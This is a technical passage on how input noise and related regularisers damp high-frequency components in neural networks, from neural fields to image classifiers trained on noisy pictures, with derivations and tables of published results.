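Camuto and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture and the same ten frequencies, all with height 1. They compared networks trained normally, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, and with the penalty R, which approximates the effect of noise in every layer. The spectra are again averages over ten runs. The networks trained with noise learned functions with less high-frequency content than the normally trained networks did, and a reviewer of the submission described the noisy and penalised networks as keeping the low frequencies.

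This result goes in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is hard to reconcile with the theory. The noise went into every layer except the last, and the formula for R counts the input as layer 0, so the input should have received noise with σ = √0.1 ≈ 0.316. Camuto and colleagues do not state their input range, but they say they follow Rahaman and colleagues, whose inputs run from 0 to 1. That range is only about three standard deviations of the noise.

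The exact filter then multiplies the five-cycle wave, the slowest of the ten, by exp(−49), or about 4 × 10⁻²². Because the inputs stop at 0 and 1, the best function under the noise can be up to 0.08 away from zero at the ends of the interval, but it is almost exactly zero in the middle. A network that had reached the minimum of this loss would have learned a nearly flat line with none of the ten waves.

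A wider input range would resolve the conflict. The noise would leave the five-cycle wave at half its height if the five cycles spanned about 8.4 units. Rescaling the inputs to unit variance, a common preparation, would spread them over only 3.5 units and leave the wave with 1.6% of its height. Alternatively, the noise may have gone only into the hidden layers. The published description doesn't settle which explanation is right, so the spectra support the claim that noise injection lowers a network's frequency content but can't test exp(−σ²ω²/2).

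The input range also affects spectral bias. Stretching the inputs by a factor of ten divides each wave's frequency per unit of input by ten, so the network learns the wave faster and noise of a given σ damps it less. Rahaman and colleagues found something similar when they placed the training points for waves of 20 to 200 cycles along curves in the input space. The more complex the curve, the more easily the network learned the fast waves, because a function that oscillates quickly along a winding curve can vary more slowly in the space around it.

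The penalised networks should also have lost the five-cycle wave on the range from 0 to 1, because the input term of R alone gives it a gain of 1/(1 + σ²ω²) ≈ 0.01. But R restricts the slope only at the training points, so a flexible network can still be steep between them. The noisy networks can't do this, because noise of σ = 0.316 covers about 60 grid spacings.

A network that leaves out the fast waves is underfitting on this task, because the target contains no measurement errors and the 50-cycle wave belongs to it as much as the five-cycle wave does. Camuto and colleagues' description of the noisy networks as not overfitting is therefore questionable here. Even with the much weaker noise of σ = 0.01, the exact filter would leave a mean squared error of 2.7 on a target whose mean square is 5.

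Some of the missing height may also come from the randomness of the noise, which worsened the fit to the same waves in the 2021 experiments by Camuto and colleagues. A cleaner experiment would add noise only to the input, with σ between about 0.005 and 0.02 on the original grid, average over several draws, and train until the height of every wave levelled off. It would then compare the ten final heights with ten predicted gains.

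### Neural fields and the return of fast learning

Spectral bias is a problem in computer graphics, where neural fields map positions to values such as the colours of a picture or the densities or distances in a three-dimensional scene. A plain network that receives only the coordinates learns coarse shapes quickly and fine detail very slowly. Practitioners therefore feed it sines of the coordinates at many frequencies, or features looked up in trainable grids of several resolutions. One popular version, the hash grid, stores the features of the finest grids in compact tables. In the kernel picture, these encodings raise κ for fast waves.

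The field can then fit fine detail before the coarse shape is right. This does little harm when the target is known at every point, but many tasks supply only indirect evidence. In scene reconstruction from photographs, for example, a pixel's colour depends on all the field values along a line of sight. A small dense blob near the camera, which graphics researchers call a floater, can produce the same pixel colour as a distant wall. Removing the blob may raise the error before lowering it, so training leaves it in place.

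Ling and colleagues remove many of these errors by adding the Gaussian offsets described earlier to query positions and gradually shrinking them to zero. They call the method stochastic preconditioning, after the preconditioners of numerical linear algebra, which transform a system of equations to make it easier to solve. Nothing else in training changes, so the method takes a few lines of code and adds almost no computation.

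The recommended starting noise level is 1–2% of the diagonal of the box that contains the scene. A cube of side 1 has a diagonal of 1.73, so σ starts between 0.017 and 0.035. The exact filter would halve the amplitude of waves of about 11 cycles per side at the lower σ and 5 at the higher, and nearly remove much finer waves. The noise level then decays exponentially and reaches zero within the first third of the training steps. The gain is one half at about 0.19/σ cycles per side, so this limit doubles at regular intervals as σ decays. If σ starts at 0.02, just under seven halvings raise the limit to 1,024 cycles per side, the finest wave that a grid with 2,048 cells per side can hold.

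Offsets can push a position out of the box. Ling and colleagues reflect such positions back inside, so on a box from 0 to 1, a query at 1.03 becomes 0.97 and one at −0.02 becomes 0.02. For repeated reflections, they take the remainder m of the coordinate after division by 2 and use m if it is at most 1, and 2 − m otherwise. Reflection keeps evenly spread queries evenly spread, whereas moving them to the nearest face would put about 1.6% of the queries along each axis exactly on the boundary for σ = 0.02, far more than on any plane inside. With reflection, the best function is a blurred version of the target and its mirror images. It is still wrong near the edges, but the error disappears as the noise goes to zero.

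Ling and colleagues stress that they blur the field and not the supervision, the data that the field should match. The derivation above shows that the two choices have the same average gradient when the signal is known, the error is squared and the queries are evenly spread. They differ when the data are photographs, because the three-dimensional scene is still unknown and so cannot be blurred. Blurring the field also works in empty regions where no data constrain it and only a regulariser acts.

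The formula for a(ω, t) agrees in part with their suggestion that the noise favours low frequencies by damping the gradients of high-frequency components. A wave whose amplitude starts at zero has an initial gradient of size κgc instead of κc. But with single samples, the gradient is smaller because the end point is lower, and the rate κ is unchanged.

### Why the detail comes back

With a noise level that changes over time, the height of each wave obeys

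da/dt = κ (g(t)c − a).

The noise changes the end point only while it is present. When the noise is off, g is 1, and the wave grows towards c at rate κ, whatever its height was before. Training on the sharp target starts from the weights that fitted the blurred one.

Suppose a network trains on the 25-cycle wave in the table with noise of σ = 0.01 for the first 30,000 steps, then without noise for another 60,000. The height of the learned wave is 0.20 when the noise stops and 0.93 at the end, compared with 0.97 after 90,000 steps without any noise. The 50-cycle wave reaches 0.45 instead of 0.59. The noise therefore has to end early enough for the network to fit the wave of interest that it learns most slowly.

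In this model the noise can only slow training, because fitting a known signal with a fixed kernel has no bad solutions to get stuck in. If annealed noise improves the final result, it must do so through parts of the problem that the model omits, and floaters are the obvious candidate. In three dimensions, blurring with σ = 0.02 reduces the peak of a Gaussian blob of width 0.005 to 1.4% of its height, while an object of width 0.2 keeps 98.5%. A tiny blob therefore does little to help fit a photograph while the noise is strong, so training has to find the large objects first. By the time the noise is low enough for training to add detail, the coarse scene is already roughly right.

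### The measured gains

Ling and colleagues trained with and without the noise for equal numbers of steps. Most of their measurements use the Chamfer distance, the average distance from points on one surface to the nearest points on the other. The last row of the table uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images. Lower is better for both, but the units differ between rows. Each value is an average over all the objects or scenes reported. NeuS and Neuralangelo are existing methods that fit surfaces to photographs.

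| Task | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces from point clouds, hash grid (5 objects) | 0.00325 | 0.00082 |
| Surfaces from photographs, NeuS (15 scenes) | 1.82 | 1.45 |
| Surfaces from photographs, NeuS with hash grid (15 scenes) | 4.58 | 1.45 |
| Surfaces from photographs, Neuralangelo (15 scenes) | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Scenes from photographs, ReLU field trained in one stage (5 scenes) | 0.415 | 0.045 |

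The largest gains are in the rows with hash grids and in the last row, where the representation can fit fine detail from the start. For NeuS with a hash grid, the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the rendered images rose from 18.6 to 28.3 decibels, which means the squared error fell to about a ninth. NeuS without the grid has more spectral bias and gained only 0.2 decibels, with nine scenes improving and six getting worse. Neuralangelo, which already unlocks its grid levels from coarse to fine, improved on all 15 scenes, by 0.4 decibels on average.

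The noise can be brief. For the point clouds, Ling and colleagues used σ = 0.02 for the first 2,000 of 100,000 steps, then set it straight to zero. This reduced the average distance fourfold and removed the need for a special initialisation that starts the field as a sphere.

The row for ReLU fields is the most informative for this section because a ReLU field isn't a network. It stores values on a regular grid of 256 cells per side, interpolates between them and applies one ReLU. Each value affects only its immediate surroundings, so the kernel is very narrow, κ should be almost the same for all but the finest waves, and the field has hardly any spectral bias. Training it directly at full resolution fails, so the original method uses four stages on successively finer grids. With noise that started at σ = 0.003 and decayed over the first 8,000 steps, a single stage matched the original, with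 an LPIPS of 0.045 against 0.049. The noise made the field learn from coarse to fine, which the representation doesn't do by itself. Training took longer, at 5.2 hours instead of 3.1, because the original method runs its first stages on small grids that need less computation.

Other results are weaker. With a field built from sine-like units (FINER), the noise cut errors more than tenfold on two of the five point-cloud objects but made two others worse. When Ling and colleagues replaced Neuralangelo's own coarse-to-fine scheme with noise on six large outdoor and indoor scenes, the average rose by 0.16 decibels. That gain came entirely from one scene, a barn, and the other five got worse by 0.04 decibels on average. In reconstructions from only six photographs, the noise improved the standard method on all five scenes but beat FreeNeRF, a specialised method that gradually admits higher frequencies,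 on only one.

A test with direct supervision, in which the network learned a known distance function, fits the explanation in terms of bad solutions. The noise greatly lowered the final loss but didn't substantially improve the extracted surface. Ling and colleagues suspect this is because the loss doesn't penalise some distortions of the field.

They also varied the noise. Uniform and squared-Gaussian noise gave similar results to Gaussian noise, so the exact form of the gain seems unimportant when the noise is temporary. Averaging several noisy samples per query before the loss barely changed the image quality of the ReLU fields, which was 33.72 decibels with one sample, 33.74 with two and 33.79 with four. For a single sine wave and permanent noise, the same averaging would have turned damping into sharpening. It makes little difference here partly because the noise is gone by the end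 of training. Rendering a pixel also combines many queries, each with its own offset, so some averaging takes place even with one sample per query.

In an extension of the method, the noise level σ varies over space, and gradient descent adjusts it along with the field. In experiments on photographs, σ became small in detailed regions and stayed large in flat ones. This happens because the lowest loss a wave can reach under noise is a fraction 1 − g² of its mean square, so reducing σ reduces the loss wherever the target varies. In a flat region, noise does not raise the loss, so there is no gradient to shrink σ. On three scenes, learning σ improved image quality by 0.02 to 0.41 decibels over a fixed schedule.

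### Weight decay has a gain too

Noise isn't the only regulariser that moves the end point. In the kernel picture, suppose that weight decay of strength λ pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The height of a wave then obeys

da/dt = κ(c − a) − λa,

and it settles at

a = c κ/(κ + λ).

Weight decay therefore damps the waves the network learns slowly. If κ falls as 1/ω², the ratio λ/κ grows as ω², and the gain has the same form as the gradient penalty's, 1/(1 + σ²ω²). With the rates from the table and λ = 0.1 per 1,000 steps, the gains are 0.91, 0.29 and 0.09 for 5, 25 and 50 cycles, almost exactly those of the gradient penalty at σ = 0.01. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* compares spectral bias to a regulariser that weights each component by the inverse of its eigenvalue, which is what weight decay does in the kernel picture.

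Actual weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the kernel of a deep network changes as it trains, so the formula is only a guide. An experiment by Rahaman and colleagues is consistent with it. They fitted a six-layer network to a narrow spike, which contains all frequencies equally, while capping the size of every weight. With tighter caps, the network failed to learn the high frequencies. Making networks deeper at a fixed cap helped them learn high frequencies much more than making them wider.

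If a network trained with both noise and weight decay is smooth, timing can distinguish the two effects. Weight decay raises a wave's settling rate from κ to κ + λ. In the example, the 50-cycle wave reaches half its final height after about 6,300 steps with weight decay and 69,000 with noise. The effects also differ when the input encoding gives all waves nearly equal κ, as a fine grid does. Weight decay then shrinks slow and fast waves by about the same factor, but input noise still damps fast waves more because its gain depends on σω and not on how the model learns.

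## Image classifiers trained on noisy pictures: two kinds of frequency and a trade-off

The input to a neural field is a position, so the function frequency of the field is also the spatial frequency of the image it represents. The input to an image classifier is the whole image, so function frequency, which describes how fast the output varies as the pixel values change, is different from spatial frequency, which describes how fine the detail in the image is. Noise on the pixels damps fast variation in the classifier's output and also makes the classifier rely less on fine detail. Most of the experiments study the second effect, which is easier to measure.

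### Why pixel noise hides fine detail first

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, each with its own spatial frequency k, measured in cycles across the picture. We scale every pattern to unit length, as we did for F in the first section, and let P(k) be the average squared coefficient of a pattern of frequency k in a collection of photographs. Gaussian noise on the pixels adds σ² to this average at every k. In photographs P(k) is far smaller at high k, so as σ grows, the noise exceeds the signal in fine patterns before it does in coarse ones.

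Suppose P(k) falls as 1/k² and σ² is 1% of the power at k = 1. Then the noise has the same power as the signal at k = 10 and nine times as much at k = 30. If the patterns are also the principal directions of the data, the shrinkage factor λ/(λ + σ²) of a linear model becomes 1/(1 + 0.01k²). For patterns at k = 1, the model keeps 99% of the weight it would have without noise. It keeps half at k = 10 and a tenth at k = 30. Doubling σ moves the point where half the weight remains from k = 10 to k = 5.

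The exponent of 2 is approximate. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) puts it 0.1 to 0.3 lower, while *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 3. The blog post *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024) measured 2.45 on a sample of photographs and suggested that smooth man-made objects had raised it. With the noise in our example, the halfway point would be at about 13 cycles for an exponent of 1.8 and 6.5 for 2.45. The same post found that the power of speech and music peaks at around 300 to 400 Hz instead of falling steadily, so white noise doesn't hide the frequencies of a sound recording in order from high to low.

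Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at each spatial frequency of CIFAR-10 pictures. They found that as noise increases, it overwhelms the high frequencies much earlier than the low ones. They also say that noise corrupts the high frequencies faster, but in their formula any given increase in noise divides the ratio by the same factor at every frequency, so the high frequencies are lost earlier only because their signal is weaker to begin with.

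This damping depends on spatial frequency, whereas the gain of the exact filter depends on function frequency. In photographs the two frequencies are linked because fine patterns are faint. If P(1) = 1, the amount of a 30-cycle pattern typically varies by only 0.033 from picture to picture, so a classifier that uses this pattern to tell cats from dogs has to change its answer over a distance of about 0.033. That takes a function frequency ω of roughly 30, which makes σω about 3 when σ = 0.1. A one-cycle pattern varies by 1, so a function frequency of 1 is enough and σω is only 0.1.

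### Error maps for each Fourier pattern

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained two convolutional networks on noisy pictures, a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The pixels ranged from 0 to 1. Each time they used a training batch, they drew a noise level uniformly between 0 and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, or between 0 and 0.4 for ImageNet, added Gaussian noise of that level, and clipped the pixels to between 0 and 1.

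They then added each Fourier pattern separately to the test pictures, at a fixed strength, and recorded the error rate. A Fourier heat map plots this error against the pattern's frequency and direction. On CIFAR-10 the added pattern had length 4 in each colour channel, which changes a typical pixel by 0.125. Training noise of σ = 0.1 has a similar length, about 3.2, but it is spread over all 1,024 patterns, so it changes the amount of each by only about 0.1. The maps therefore show whether a classifier that tolerates many small changes also tolerates one large change.

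The ordinary CIFAR-10 model was very sensitive to all but the lowest spatial frequencies. The noise-trained model was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. Yin and colleagues measured the loss at low frequencies with random noise of length 8, filtered to at most one cycle across the picture in each direction, which looks like a change of tint or a broad gradient. The ordinary model had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one on this noise, but did much worse on high-frequency noise.

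The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, benchmarks that add synthetic weather, blur, noise and other damage to the test pictures at five levels of severity. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the severities.

| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
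| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 50.9 | 57.4 |

Noise training raised average accuracy on both benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points on clean pictures and by much more on fog and low contrast. The drop on clean pictures makes sense because fine detail contains real signal. When Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on pictures with the low frequencies removed, the models reached over 50% accuracy using features that people can hardly see. By the bias-variance rule for a single coefficient, damping a component that holds this much signal can easily increase the overall error.

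Yin and colleagues attribute the losses on fog and low contrast to a greater reliance on coarse patterns, which these corruptions change most. Their appendix reports a CIFAR-10 model trained without noise, behind a filter that kept only the lowest 15 of 32 frequencies in each direction. It lost 8 points on fog and 13 on low contrast, about half as much as the noise-trained model. Reliance on coarse patterns therefore accounts for some of the loss, but probably not all of it.

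The rest may come from the smoothness of the function. A classifier that has learned to ignore pixel changes of 0.1 may also ignore a real edge of height 0.1, and lowering the contrast, as fog also does, shrinks taller edges to about that height. Noise training also does more than remove fine detail. The filtered model reached only 74.5% on shot noise, compared with 92.3% for the noise-trained model. The filter lets through about 22% of the power of white noise, and only the noise-trained model was trained on noisy images.

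Even without noise in training, models can rely heavily on coarse patterns. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied ResNet-50 models on tasks where texture determines the class. Mild fog cut their accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing the low frequencies from the pictures recovered up to 40%. Blur, which removes fine detail, had little effect. On tasks like these, training with input noise would make the model rely even more on the coarse features that fog destroys.

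### Training on noise that resembles fog

Training on white noise can protect a classifier against high-frequency damage, but training on low-frequency noise did not protect one against fog when Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They measured how strongly the fog corruption changes each Fourier pattern on average, then trained a model on random noise with the same strength at each pattern. According to its heat map, this model tolerated low-frequency patterns better than the ordinary model did. But it was less accurate on the benchmark's fog at every severity, scoring 91% compared with the ordinary model's 96% at the mildest level and 46% compared with 74% at the most severe.

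Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because photographs have little power there, but can't easily ignore low ones. The shrinkage factor leads to the same conclusion. White noise is strong compared with the signal only at high k, whereas noise shaped like fog is strong where photographs are strong, so training on it makes a model rely less on the patterns that contain most of the picture. This noise also copies only the average strength of fog at each frequency, not the way fog fades a scene, so a model that tolerates the noise may not tolerate fog. A Fourier heat map can therefore improve in the region a corruption occupies while accuracy on that corruption drops sharply.

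Other augmentations avoid the trade-off on this benchmark. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, a learned mixture of picture transformations, and training with it still gave 96.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 94.6% in fog and 86.1% on average over the corruptions. Its accuracy on shot noise was 78.3%, lower than that of noise training.

### Noise in patches, and noise for one of two models

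Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, added Gaussian noise only inside a randomly placed square, to keep the benefits of noise without losing clean accuracy. With a very large square this becomes ordinary input noise, and with very strong noise it approaches Cutout, which blanks out a square. For each method they chose the setting that was most robust to Gaussian noise among those above a minimum clean accuracy, or the most accurate setting if none reached the minimum. The table gives corruption error relative to an ordinary model, which is the ResNet-50 for both ImageNet networks.

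| Network and data | Measure | No noise | Noise on the whole picture | Noise in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 96.2% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| | Corruption error | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 76.4% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| | Corruption error | 1.000 | 0.898 | 0.872 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
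| | Corruption error | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.736 |

Adding noise to patches beat adding it to the whole picture on nearly every measure, though the ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy with patches, contrary to the paper's title. The larger ResNet-200 lost no clean accuracy even with noise on the whole picture, as long as σ was at most 0.1. With σ up to 0.2, its clean accuracy fell to 78.1%. The loss of clean accuracy thus depends on the strength of the noise and on the network.

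The theory of linear models predicts the opposite result for CIFAR-10. In a linear model, only the average covariance of the noise matters, so noise in a patch is equivalent to weaker noise on the whole picture. The best setting used a patch of 25 by 25 pixels and σ up to 1. Even after pixel values are clipped, this adds more than ten times as much noise power, averaged over the picture, as the competing version with σ up to 0.1. A linear model trained with these patches would therefore use fine detail much less. The network used it more, probably because it can recognise which part of a picture is noisy, ignore the fine detail there, and use it everywhere else.

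Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also made heat maps of how much the first layer's activations change when a Fourier pattern is added to the picture. In networks trained with noise on the whole picture, the first layer hardly responded to high spatial frequencies. In networks trained with noise in patches, it did respond, but the final predictions remained fairly insensitive. Multiplying the layer by a constant would change every value in the map by the same factor, so it can't explain the shift between frequencies. The maps are therefore better evidence of damping in a hidden layer than the weight norms were, although they concern spatial frequency. The noise on the whole picture had σ up to 1 for these maps, much stronger than in the accuracy results.

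In object detection on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, adding noise to the whole picture lowered the average precision from 33.2 to 29.3, while adding it in patches raised the precision to 34.2. Whole-picture noise lowered precision by 16% for small objects and 9% for large ones, as we would expect if fine detail matters more for recognising small objects.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, accepted the trade-off and trained two models, whose predictions they averaged. They trained one with noise and blur and the other with changes of contrast. They also penalised the first model for differences between neighbouring positions in its first layer's output. This limits variation across the picture, whereas a gradient penalty limits how the output changes when the picture changes. Penalising these differences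 led to a similar trade-off. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reduced the corruption error from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the clean error from 11.8% to 14.8% and worsened the results on low-frequency corruptions.

### Function frequency in trained classifiers

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured function frequency, which none of these experiments did, by following a classifier's output along straight lines between pictures, as described in the first section. They compared lines between two pictures of the same class with lines between pictures of different classes, using 200 random pairs for every class and every pair of classes in CIFAR-10. For each line they calculated the share of the output's Fourier amplitude above 0.05 cycles per sample.

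Their six CIFAR-10 networks had test accuracies from 89.4% to 95.8%. The more accurate networks had higher frequencies between classes and lower frequencies within a class. Longer training, more data and better augmentation had the same effect. Better classifiers therefore change little near the examples of a class and sharply at the boundaries. In ten ImageNet models, the gap between the two frequencies also widened with training, but the frequency within classes rose in some of them. In a ResNet-50, the frequency within a class was higher for classes with more varied pictures.

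Differences in accuracy must produce part of this trend. If a network misclassifies only one of two images from the same class, its output has to change along the line between them. If errors on the two images are independent, the least accurate network classifies both correctly for about 80% of the lines, and the most accurate for about 92%. Comparing only correctly classified pairs would remove this effect.

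This experiment used Mixup (which blends pairs of pictures), AutoAugment and the similar RandAugment, but not Gaussian noise. The solution for two training points suggests that noise could produce the same pattern, since weak noise makes the function flat near each point and steep in between. Weak Mixup widened the gap between the two kinds of line and improved accuracy, while strong Mixup did the reverse, so the strength of the noise would presumably matter too.

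The measurement might also miss much of what noise does. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues sampled the CIFAR-10 lines at a spacing of one unit, after scaling the pixels to unit variance. Noise of σ = 0.1 on the original pixels is about 0.4 in these units. The exact filter would then keep 99% of a wave at the threshold frequency and 45% of the fastest wave that this spacing can capture. It would blur a sharp class boundary over less than the distance between samples, so detecting the blur would require finer sampling near the boundary. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also point out that the lines pass through blends of two photographs that don't look like real pictures.

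They also found a link between the two kinds of frequency. When they added waves to the training labels along individual Fourier patterns, networks learned the waves most easily along patterns of low but nonzero spatial frequency. This could be because photographs vary most in these directions or because of the architecture of convolutional networks, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

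### Noise in current vision models

Recent work still finds the trade-off with simple noise training. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varied the share of noisy pictures in CIFAR-10 training. Making only 5% of them noisy substantially reduced the loss on noisy test pictures, and noise with σ = 0.1 did little harm on clean ones. At σ = 0.5, results were worse on both. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injected noise with a structured covariance into convolutional networks and vision transformers. Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew, while robustness to adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to cause errors, was best at an intermediate noise strength.

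Changing when the noise appears seems to help more. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) inserted one epoch of noisy pictures after every five clean epochs and scaled the noisy updates to 0.4 times the size of the last clean ones. The table gives their results with Gaussian noise for networks they pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Lower values are better throughout.

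| Network | Noise | Clean error | Corruption error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | None | 20.1 | 69.5 | 55.9 |
| | Interleaved | 19.5 | 66.1 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer with AugMix | None | 17.8 | 62.4 | 48.6 |
| | Interleaved | 17.5 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 25.8 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
| | Interleaved | 25.5 | 88.2 | 62.4 |

The gains on corrupted pictures are much larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.4 points. The gains on clean pictures are less certain, since the largest, 0.6 points, is less than twice its standard error. Impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, worked better than Gaussian noise for the ResNet-50 but worse for the vision transformer.

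The trade-off returned when Wiemann and colleagues gave the noise more weight in training. In a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the clean error was 25.7% without noise and 24.9% with the standard recipe. It rose to 27.6% when they stopped scaling down the noisy updates, while the corruption error fell from 47.5 to 43.1. More frequent noisy epochs also tended to raise the clean error and lower the corruption error. In a separate run with long blocks of impulse noise, clean accuracy dropped sharply at the start of each noisy block and recovered soon afterwards, much as a neural field regains its detail once the noise ends.

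Wiemann and colleagues describe the effect of Gaussian noise as a penalty on curvature, with no Jacobian term. They mean the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which includes Bishop's gradient term, so this is the same penalty as before. They think the gains on clean images come from the noise pushing the network out of poor minima, which would be an implicit effect. Averaging the loss over several noise draws per step would test this.

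Patches of noise also work in self-supervised training, where a model learns from pictures without labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes for 200 epochs, with and without noisy patches. A simple classifier on top of the frozen model then measured its accuracy. With patches, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 48.7% on pictures with Gaussian noise and from 73.5% to 74.1% on clean ones. It also rose from 38.4% to 40.2% in fog, where noise on the whole picture had done so much damage to the 2019 networks. The price was small and fell on blurred pictures, where accuracy dropped from 37.2% to 35.4% for Gaussian blur. (The formula for the patches gives the noise a mean of one, so it probably multiplies the pixels instead of being added to them.)

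Zhang and colleagues then combined the patches with a schedule that uses low-resolution pictures for the first three quarters of training. On the 100 classes, this raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 46.8% to 52.9% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On all of ImageNet, with a larger transformer, the robustness gain disappeared. Corruption error was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for standard training, and clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%. The combined method still cut training time from 16.6 days to 10.3.
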